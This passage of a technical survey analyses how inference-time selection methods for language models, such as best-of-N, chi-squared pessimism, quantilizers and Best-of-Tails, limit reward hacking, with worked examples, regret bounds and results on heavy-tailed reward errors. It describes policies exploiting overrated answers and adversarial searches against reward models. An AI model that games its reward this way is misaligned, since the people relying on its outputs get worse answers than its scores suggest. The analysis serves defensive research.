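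Later papers prove similar bounds in other settings. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a selector that first removes answers with a poor estimated safety score. Its bound has a penalty term in β and C, a reward-error term, and a term proportional to the error of the safety score. The last term arises because the filter may remove answers that are good and safe. *Best-of-Majority* covers the case where a system can submit k answers and only the best one counts. It keeps the answers that occur often in the sample and submits the k of those with the highest scores, which reduces the reward-error term to √(C·ε²/k).

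### The running example as β changes

With unlimited samples, the results in the running example depend only on β. The last column uses the bound for the exact solution, with C = 10 and ε² = 0.001.

| β | Share of exploits | Expected true reward | Regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
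| 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 10.9% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.0002 | 50.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 5.1 |

The theoretical choice of β, ε/√C, is 0.01, close to the true optimum of about 0.04. Every β between 0.003 and 0.044 outperforms best-of-N at its peak. However, the guarantee is loose and allows ten times the actual regret at β = 0.01.

At β = 0.0001 the algorithm returns only exploits, even though Huang and colleagues describe it as "scaling-monotonic". They mean that for a fixed β the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so drawing more samples cannot push true reward below a fixed floor. In the example, that floor is 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.70 at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.0001 it is far below zero and rules out no outcome.

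The term still allows true reward to fall as N grows if it starts above the floor, as Huang and colleagues note in a footnote. This happens in the running example at β = 0.0002. The version of the algorithm in their experiments uses the same N answers for both steps and returns the best-of-N answer if it accepts none. With 37 answers, it behaves exactly like best-of-37 and has a true reward of 0.86. As N grows, its true reward falls to 0.45 and stays there, whereas best-of-N's would fall to zero.

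The developer still has to choose β, and the recommended value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. Estimating ε from true rewards has the same problem as HedgeTune. If the calibration set contains no exploit, the estimated error is zero, and so is the recommended β. With β at zero, the policy would return only exploits.

The developer does better by again assuming the worst case of 0.6% exploits after seeing none among 500 answers. If each exploit has an error of 1, ε is 0.077, and with C = 10 the recommended β is 0.024. The true reward is then 0.89, against 0.83 for best-of-N under the same assumption. When in doubt, a larger β is the safer choice, because too large a value only moves the method back towards the base policy, while too small a value can make it much worse.

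### Experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sets of questions with checkable answers: the roughly 1,000 test problems of GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The base policies included Phi-3-Mini, Phi-3-Small, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-3B. Four reward models with 1.4 to about 8 billion parameters scored the answers. For each question, the researchers generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

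On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased. With a tuned β, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept improving, while its average proxy reward levelled off.

Their main comparison is between InferenceTimePessimism with the best β and best-of-8,192. Gains are relative to the base policy's accuracy, so a 10% gain would raise 50% accuracy to 55%. On GSM8K, the gains with OASST and with the largest reward model, ArmoRM, were as follows, with standard errors between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

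| Base policy | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With OASST, hard selection made every base policy worse, while pessimism produced a small gain. With ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 beat pessimism for every base policy, and by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. The results for Mistral-7B on MATH were similar. With OASST, pessimism gained 10% while best-of-8,192 lost 20%, but with ArmoRM, pessimism gained 91% and best-of-8,192 gained 102%.

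Pessimism had the higher average in 28 of the 44 combinations of task, base policy and reward model, best-of-8,192 had the higher average in 15, and one was a tie. Many of these differences are smaller than the statistical error, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors range from about 5 to 11 points. Pessimism was ahead in ten of the eleven combinations with OASST and tied in the other, but it was ahead in only four of the eleven with ArmoRM.

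In a few cases, hedging did not help at any β. With OASST, Phi-3-Small's selected answers were slightly worse than its unselected ones on both MATH and MMLU, although the differences are within statistical error. On AlpacaEval-2.0, where a language model compares answers to open-ended instructions, the researchers used only 128 prompts and found no significant difference between the methods.

The score distributions help explain why the reward model matters so much. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of correct and incorrect answers separately. Under ArmoRM, the highest-scoring incorrect answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-N with a large enough N would always return a correct answer. They acknowledge that their method can be too conservative in such cases.

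Performance was fairly robust to β, but β typically had to be tuned to avoid reward hacking entirely. At small β, accuracy dipped slightly when N was small. In those cases, rejection sampling often accepted nothing, so the algorithm fell back on best-of-N.

### Comparison with a well-tuned best-of-N

The comparison above gives pessimism an advantage, because it uses the best of several values of β but a single, very large N. When N is also tuned, Huang and colleagues find that the two methods perform similarly. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026), the second of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, read the same experiments as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either because it was more accurate or because it needed fewer samples.

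Huang and colleagues attribute the similar performance to the tasks. When an answer is either right or wrong, the natural comparison policy returns correct answers in the same relative proportions as the base policy. The ratio of its probability to the base policy's is then the same for every correct answer, so the average and maximum ratios are equal. Under this condition, their theorem for best-of-N already gives nearly the optimal rate. They expect pessimism to have a clearer advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging a whole proof instead of its final answer, but leave that test to future work.

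Sriraman and Block also question how performance is measured. People usually evaluate open-ended answers by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from a reference model, and reward models learn from the same kind of pairwise comparison. Win rate depends only on which answer is better, whereas the chi-squared solution depends on how far apart the scores are. Sriraman and Block prove that tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate if the reward model ranks most pairs of typical answers correctly, and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse.

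A variant of the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose good answers have a proxy and true reward of 0.51 instead of 0.9, so they are only slightly better than mediocre ones. Best-of-37 returns a good answer 94% of the time and wins 91% of comparisons with a random answer from the base policy, counting ties as half. The chi-squared method wins at most 63% for any β, because it gives good answers, which lead mediocre ones by 0.01, little extra weight compared with exploits, which lead by 0.5.

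However, best-of-37 has a slightly lower expected true reward than the base policy here (0.49 against 0.50), because the occasional worthless answer outweighs many tiny improvements. Which method is better therefore depends on whether a rare, very bad answer matters more to the user than many small improvements. Under either measure, best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking at large N. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a different regulariser based on limiting the probability ratio.

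## Capping how much more likely any answer can become

Sriraman and Block's regulariser caps the probability ratio at a fixed value. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced this idea about ten years earlier in a paper on "quantilizers", which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned with AI agents in general. For example, an agent that maximises its profit on the stock market might cause a crash if its utility function doesn't account for crashes.

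### Quantilizers and the bound on cost

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q. It ranks the base policy's answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping the base policy's relative probabilities. At q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always returning the top-scoring answer. At q = 0.1, answers in the top tenth become ten times as likely and all others are never returned.

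Now let c(y) be any non-negative cost of an answer y, such as the harm from an invented reference. The developer doesn't need to be able to measure it. Writing π_q for the quantilizer, the proof of Taylor's bound takes two lines:

π_q(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every answer y, so

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·c(y) = E_ref[c]/q.

The average cost therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q. The scores don't appear in the proof, so the bound holds even if the reward model is wrong about every answer.

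The same bound holds for best-of-N with a factor of N, because best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same guarantee, but the quantilizer's answers rank higher, at the 95th percentile on average compared with the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-N needs 19 samples to average the 95th percentile, which raises the factor in its bound to 19.

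If the developer knows the base policy's average cost, but any single answer's cost could be arbitrarily large, some quantilizer always achieves the best guaranteed value of proxy reward minus cost. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the answers with the largest probability ratio, so the expected cost is the base policy's average times that ratio. Among policies whose ratio never exceeds 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it gives the top-scoring answers the full ratio and the rest zero probability. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) cites this result for Taylor's original setting.

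The cap applies to whatever the method selects as one unit. If an agent quantilises each of ten successive actions at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 10^10 times as likely. To keep the factor to at most 10, the developer has to quantilise over whole sequences.

### The running example as q changes

| q | Exploits | Good answers | Mediocre answers | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
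| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% | 0.70 |
| 0.101 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

The best q is 0.101, the combined share of exploits and good answers. At this setting, both kinds of answer have a probability ratio of 9.9. No method can achieve a higher true reward here unless it gives some lower-scoring answers a larger ratio than higher-scoring ones. The chi-squared method comes very close to this reward, but it always gives exploits a slightly larger ratio than good answers. Any q between about 0.023 and 0.109 outperforms best-of-N at its peak.

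The cost bound also suggests how to choose q. Take the cost to be the amount by which the score exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. Then

expected true reward ≥ average proxy reward − (the base policy's average overestimate)/q.

The base policy's average overestimate is 0.001, because the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by a full point. At q = 0.101, the right-hand side is 0.901 − 0.010 = 0.891, which equals the true reward.

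A developer who doesn't know the average overestimate can guess it and choose the q that maximises the right-hand side. Every guess between 0.0001 and 0.0405 leads to q = 0.101. A developer who saw no exploits among 500 answers and assumed the worst case of 0.6% would choose almost exactly the right value, whereas best-of-N with the same assumption had a true reward of 0.83. A guess of zero would be disastrous, as it is for the chi-squared method. The safe range is wide because there is a large gap in score between good and mediocre answers; if scores were smoothly spread, the chosen q would change with the guess.

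### Quantilising when some rewards are corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilising to agents that move between states and receive a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the reward the agent observes differs from the true one. The paper's example is a house-cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

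Without any limit on the corruption, no agent can do well. The observed rewards are then compatible with opposite true rewards, and every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. For their simple quantilising agent, Everitt and colleagues therefore make three assumptions:

- At most a share s of the states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach every state and can stay in any state it chooses.
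- For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states, for instance, have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Because at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward that high, the chosen state is corrupt with probability at most s/(1 − δ). The average regret per step is therefore at most

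1 − δ·(1 − s/(1 − δ)),

which is smallest at δ = 1 − √s, where it equals 1 − (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most 0.06. For 1% the limit is 0.19, and for 10% it is 0.53.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1 with only two corrupt states. A Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. Randomising helps because corrupt states are often the ones a maximiser seeks out. Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would not help if the corrupt states were distributed at random.

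The third assumption fails in the running example, where 90% of answers have a true reward below 0.6, so the limit of 0.06 doesn't apply. The argument still works if we use the actual share of answers above the threshold. With δ = 0.9, that share is 10.1%, which gives a true reward of at least 0.9·(1 − 0.001/0.101), or 0.891 again.

Another of their examples shows that the result depends on what the agent samples from. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that chooses actions at random, favoring higher rewards, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. An agent that samples from the two states avoids the corrupt one half the time. A quantilizer for a language model resembles the first agent if the base policy has many ways of wording the same exploit, because the risk depends on their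 combined share of the policy's answers.

The second assumption is also rarely realistic, since most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar bound for a more general agent, which samples among policies that earn their rewards in different states. But that agent must estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* likewise calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

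### A quantilizer for language models

Selecting among a language model's answers is much easier, because the developer can sample whole answers and score them. Sriraman and Block's paper of March 2026 contains a method for this, which they call E_M-regularised best-of-N. It measures distance from the base policy by

E_M(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[max(0, ρ − M)],

where ρ is the probability ratio and M is the cap. The divergence is zero as long as no ratio exceeds M. Above the cap, only the excess counts. The method aims for the policy that maximises

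E_π[r̂] − R_max·E_M(π‖π_ref).

The objective subtracts R_max for each unit of probability above the cap, and no answer's score can add more than that. Exceeding the cap therefore never improves the objective, and the best policy gives the top-scoring answers exactly M times their base-policy probability until their probabilities add up to 1. These answers are the top 1/M of the base policy's output, so the policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block derive the policy from their own objective and don't cite Taylor.

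The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Keep the N/M answers with the highest scores, rounding the number up and breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of these at random, each with the same probability.

If N is at most M, step 2 keeps a single answer and the method is best-of-N. For larger N, the method is an empirical quantilizer, which uses the top of the sample in place of the top of the base policy's whole distribution. For any sample size, no answer becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy, so Taylor's cost bound holds exactly.

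The empirical version sometimes returns answers from just below the true cut-off. With M = 2 and N = 100, about 4% of its answers come from the lower half of the base policy's distribution. This is four times the limit of 1/N that Sriraman and Block state for its total variation distance from the exact policy (the share of probability on which the two differ), so their limit is too low. Their main theorem is unaffected, because they prove it by calculating the average rank of the returned answer directly, and answers just below the cut-off hardly lower that average.

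In the running example, however, the method can return a mediocre answer that passes the cut-off. With 100 samples and M = 10, it keeps ten answers, but the sample often contains fewer than ten good ones, so its true reward is 0.85. At M = 20 it keeps five answers, and its true reward is 0.88. With 1,000 samples, M = 20 still gives 0.88, whereas best-of-1,000 falls to 0.33.

### The guarantee for win rate

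Sriraman and Block calculate win rate against a random answer from the base policy, and they also measure the reward model's quality by comparing pairs of answers. The pairwise error, ε_pw, is the average disagreement between proxy and true reward about which of two random answers is better. A reversed ranking counts as 1, and a tie under only one reward counts as half. In the running example, the two rewards disagree when exactly one of the answers is an exploit, so ε_pw is 2·0.001·0.999, or about 0.002.

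Their Theorem 5 bounds the win-rate regret of the empirical quantilizer against any comparison policy π*. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

E_M(π*‖π_ref) + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

The first term is the loss from a cap too low to imitate the comparison policy, the second is the loss from ranking errors, and the third is the loss from the finite sample. In the running example, a comparison policy that returns only good answers has a ratio of 10 on each. The first term is therefore zero with M = 10, and the constants in the proof give a regret of at most 0.04 for large N. Since the comparison policy wins 95% of the time, the quantilizer is guaranteed to win at least 91% of the time, and its actual win rate is 94%.

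Only the bound is monotone in N, although Sriraman and Block describe the method itself that way. With M = 20, raising N from 20 to 21 increases the number of answers kept from one to two. This lowers the win rate measured by the proxy reward from 95% to 93%, and the true reward in the running example from 0.83 to 0.80. A developer can avoid these dips by making N a multiple of M. Setting M too large is a more serious problem. At M = 1,000, the method is identical to best-of-N for every N up to 1,000, so it collapses in the same way.

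The theorem also covers comparisons with answers from another model, such as the strong reference models often used in benchmarks. The terms in M are then multiplied by L, the largest ratio between the reference model's probability for an answer and the base policy's. The finite-sample term becomes √(M/N), which shrinks more slowly as N grows. L may be very large if the reference model often produces answers that the base policy almost never does.

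### Why the verdict on best-of-N changes

For ordinary best-of-N, the proof of Theorem 3 gives a win-rate regret of at most

(M + N)·ε_pw + E_M(π*‖π_ref) + ½·exp(−N/M),

where M can now take any positive value, because it appears only in the analysis. In the running example with M = 10, the bound is lowest at N = 32, where it equals 0.10. The actual regret there is 0.05, so this guarantee is much closer to the truth than those for expected reward in earlier sections.

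Theorem 4 shows that for every method that only samples and scores answers, there is a problem with pairwise error at most ε on which the method's regret is at least a constant times the smallest possible value of M·ε + E_M(π*‖π_ref). Best-of-N with a well-chosen N reaches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no method of this kind can have a much better worst-case guarantee for win rate. For expected reward, however, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N can fall clearly short of the best rate.

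Part of the explanation is that the two results measure the reward model's error differently. Suppose 1% of answers score 0.3 too high, which puts them above all others. The root mean squared error ε is 0.03, yet best-of-100 returns one of these answers 63% of the time. Examples like this make best-of-N look bad when error is measured by ε. But the pairwise error ε_pw is about 0.02, because each overrated answer may be ranked wrongly against almost every other answer. At N = 100, N·ε_pw is about 2, so the win-rate bound guarantees nothing for best-of-100 with this reward model.

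The rest of the explanation is that win rate ignores how much better or worse an answer is. That is why best-of-37 did well on win rate but not on expected true reward in the earlier variant of the running example, where good answers were only slightly better than mediocre ones. In that variant, a quantilizer with q = 0.101 wins 94% of comparisons and has an expected true reward of 0.505, slightly above the base policy's 0.500. The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so a large lead in score gives exploits no advantage over good answers.

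A good win rate alone does not protect against rare disasters. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, any method's expected-reward regret can be arbitrarily large even when its pairwise error is close to zero. Taylor's cost bound also applies to their empirical quantilizer, and it limits the expected harm from such disasters, provided the base policy's own expected harm is small. Best-of-N has this protection only while N is small. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where monotonicity isn't needed, because the cap M requires tuning just as N does.

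### What the cap costs in performance

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety includes the objection that limiting optimisation reduces performance too much. A quantilizer can't make any kind of answer more than 1/q times as likely, so the inequality that limits harm also limits success. That limit matters less in the running example, where good answers are common and the quantilizer's true reward of 0.89 is higher than that of best-of-N at any N.

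Suppose the base policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer solves it at most 1% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 with an accurate reward model would solve it 63% of the time. To succeed half the time, the quantilizer would need a q of 0.002 or less, and the cap would then allow harm to rise 500-fold. Any method with the same cap faces this trade-off, so the objection is strong for tasks that the base policy rarely solves.

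When good answers are common, the loss is much smaller. In the earlier case of a perfect reward model with evenly spread scores, the quantilizer's average true reward at q = 0.1 is 0.95, against 0.99 for best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing is the best choice only if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that otherwise it is usually best to imitate the base policy. The good answers in the running example meet this condition. But if the base policy's average overestimate were above 0.0405, the rule for choosing q would give q = 1, meaning no selection.

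Sriraman and Block's paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the loss is with real reward models. A developer can reduce the loss by training the base policy to produce good answers more often, because a larger q is then enough. This helps only if the training doesn't also make exploits more common.

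## How the tails of the scores and of their errors decide which penalty works

The worst failures of selection come from rare answers with extreme scores, so the choice of penalty depends on the tails of two distributions. The tail of the errors describes how often the reward model overrates an answer by a very large amount. The tail of the scores describes how the proxy rewards are spread near their maximum, whether or not they are accurate. A developer can see the scores by sampling, but measuring the errors also requires true rewards. Researchers use "heavy-tailed" for both, which makes their results look more similar than they are.

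### The cost of favouring a rare answer

Suppose a policy copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise returns one particular answer that the base policy produces once in a million attempts. The probability ratio is about 10,000 for that answer and 0.99 for all others. The KL divergence, measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, is

0.01·ln(10,000) + 0.99·ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08,

and the chi-squared divergence is

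½·(0.000001·10,000² + 0.01²) ≈ 50.

This policy is closer to the base policy than best-of-2 is in KL divergence, but 300 times further away in chi-squared divergence. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.17.

Moving a small probability a onto answers with base probability p raises the KL divergence by about a·ln(a/p) and the chi-squared divergence by about a²/(2p). If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence would rise only to 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence to 50,000.

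The move adds at most 0.01 to the average proxy reward if scores lie between 0 and 1, but it adds 10 if the rare answer scores 1,000.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can go arbitrarily far. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, while the normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed.

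Their Theorem 1 states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base distribution. The proof constructs it by raising the total probability of all rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This raises the average by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(c/(t·p)), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

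The table shows this for c = 10. The power-law tail has p = 1/t³ and the exponential tail has p = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability above t after the move | KL, power law | Chi-squared, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 5,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 50,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 50 million | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, raising the average by 10 still requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Theorem 2 generalizes this to light-tailed distributions, for which a limit on KL divergence also limits the average, and the gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

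Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models that write token by token. If the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, and their true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

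The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score highly, and that training may well produce one of those instead. Best-of-N can't produce the theorem's policies at ordinary sample sizes, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely, and the policy in the table's second row makes some answers 10 million times as likely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* for scores whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. The average proxy reward of best-of-N then grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ). But this limits only the proxy reward, and if the errors are independent and have such a tail with θ below 1, a bounded true reward under best-of-N still falls back to the base policy's average at large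 N.

Soft best-of-N loses its main advantage when scores are heavy-tailed. The average of exp(λ·r̂) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution does not exist. With a power-law tail, the top score's lead over the others keeps growing with N, so the method behaves more and more like ordinary best-of-N.

### Which errors each limit can handle

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error rises by at most √(2·χ²·variance), where "variance" means the variance of the errors under the base policy. A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small rise whenever this variance is finite, as it is for the power law in the table.

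If the tail is p = 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The same construction with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 then has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.05. The reward-model error ε is also infinite, so Huang and colleagues' bound for InferenceTimePessimism gives no guarantee.

By Taylor's cost bound, capping the probability ratio at M lets the average size of the errors grow at most M-fold, which is a useful limit as long as that average is finite. So a KL limit requires tails no heavier than exponential, a chi-squared limit requires a finite variance, and a cap requires only a finite average.

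Zhang and colleagues place all three measures in one family, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + 2·χ²), and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. They prove that limiting the divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy reward finite for tails like exp(−x^θ). The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails, which are heavier. In training experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, they report that higher orders kept proxy and gold reward more closely aligned than KL did.

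### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the best KL-penalised policy can grow without limit as the regularisation strength β shrinks to zero. This happens if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit (Theorem 4). For example, if both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy's true reward is 1/β, so halving β doubles it.

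The theorem is slightly too broad. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1 instead, the true reward is still 1/β, but only for β above 1. At smaller values, the proxy reward can grow faster than its penalty and no best policy exists, so the true reward of the best policy never exceeds 1. Theorem 6, which covers selecting answers above a threshold as a quantilizer does, excludes this case by requiring the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential. Theorem 5 shows that for sufficiently heavy-tailed independent errors, raising the threshold eventually returns the true reward to the base policy's average.

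Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The errors have a variance of 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. They average zero at every level of true reward and have light tails, yet the highest scores go to overrated middling answers. True reward therefore stays bounded however hard the selection. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because an answer with a true reward near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a given score.)

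Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell under strong optimisation, although open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward explains why true reward fell despite this. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

### What the 2024 measurements found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed. The Pythia-based model's scores on random token sequences also looked normally distributed, but the shape of Starling's distribution on 30,000 such sequences was ambiguous.

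Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimisation method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Returning it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02. With a heavy-tailed reward model, the same divergence would have raised the average score far more.

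This evidence comes from two models from 2024 and concerns scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't prove them. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, adds that they did not check whether the fitted tail shape depends on the threshold for the tail.

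### What bounded scores change

A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, the average proxy reward can rise by at most R_max·√(KL/2), so a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 could gain at most about 1% of the range. This rules out unlimited reward at almost no divergence, and Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores are always bounded. In practice, it matters whether the largest scores are far above the typical ones.

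Reward hacking remains possible with tightly bounded scores, as in the running example, where they all lie between 0.5 and 1.

Even when exploits' scores are bounded, the two penalties differ in how they treat rare exploits. With the tilted distribution, exploits become as common as good answers at λ = 46. If exploits were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, this would happen at λ = 115, only 2.5 times as large. For the chi-squared solution, the corresponding β falls from 0.0002 to 0.0000002, a factor of 1,000. The chi-squared penalty therefore protects much better against very rare exploits.

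A developer can bound any score by passing it through an S-shaped function, but heavy-tailed errors still do the same damage to best-of-N, because it depends only on the order of the answers and the function doesn't change that order. Bounding can also discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, it has no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

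### Best-of-Tails

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, chooses a penalty for each prompt based on the tail of the scores. It divides scores by R_max so that they lie between 0 and 1, and assumes that the share of answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The share of answers scoring above 0.9 is then 79% at κ = 10, 10% at κ = 1, and one in ten billion at κ = 0.1. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, by which they mean that many answers score near the maximum, not that large errors are common.

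The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate κ from the top K scores, with K about √N. The estimate, known as the Hill estimator, is the average of ln(g/g_i), where g_i is the distance of the i-th score from 1 and g is that of score K + 1.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over a set of prompts.
4. Give each answer the weight (1 + (α − 1)·r̂/β)^(1/(α−1)) and return one at random in proportion to these weights.

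Suppose N = 16 and the top five scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The distances from 1 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the estimate is the average of ln 5, ln 2.5, ln 1.67 and ln 1.25, or 0.81. With κ₀ = 0.1, this gives α = 1.89.

The weights come from the Tsallis divergences, a family that runs from KL at α = 1 to chi-squared at α = 2. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(r̂/β), as in soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is 1 + r̂/β, which is linear in the score. Hsu and colleagues call the exponential weight optimistic and the linear weight pessimistic.

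However, this linear weight lacks the threshold that excludes low-scoring answers in Huang and colleagues' chi-squared solution. Zhang and colleagues derive the general form with a threshold τ, where the weight is max(0, r̂ − τ)^(1/(α−1)). In the running example, the linear weight gets a true reward of at most 0.57 at any β, because most returned answers are still mediocre. InferenceTimePessimism reaches 0.89. Lowering α to 1.1 raises the result without a threshold to 0.87 at very small β. Without a threshold, α therefore controls how strongly the method favors high scores, as well as how it treats extreme scores.

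### The regret analysis

To justify the rule for α, Hsu and colleagues compare methods by the part of a regret bound that depends on the weights w:

2·exp(−N·E[w]/max w) + ε·√(E[w²])/E[w] − gain in proxy reward,

where the averages are over the base policy's answers. The first term is the loss from a finite sample. The second limits the scoring error of the returned answers, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that justifies the chi-squared penalty.

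They then approximate these terms for very large and very small κ. For large κ, the factor that multiplies ε in soft selection is about 1 + 1/(4β²κ), which grows without bound as β shrinks, while the factor for linear weights stays bounded. For small κ, the two factors are about equal and soft selection gains more proxy reward. They conclude that selection should be pessimistic when a prompt has many answers near the top score and optimistic when it has few.

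The large-κ approximation is valid only if β is not small. Calculating the averages exactly for β = 0.1 gives a different result.

| κ | Weights | Factor multiplying ε | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exponential | 1.11 | 0.081 |
| 10 | Linear | 1.02 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | Exponential | 3.02 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | Linear | 1.09 | 0.036 |

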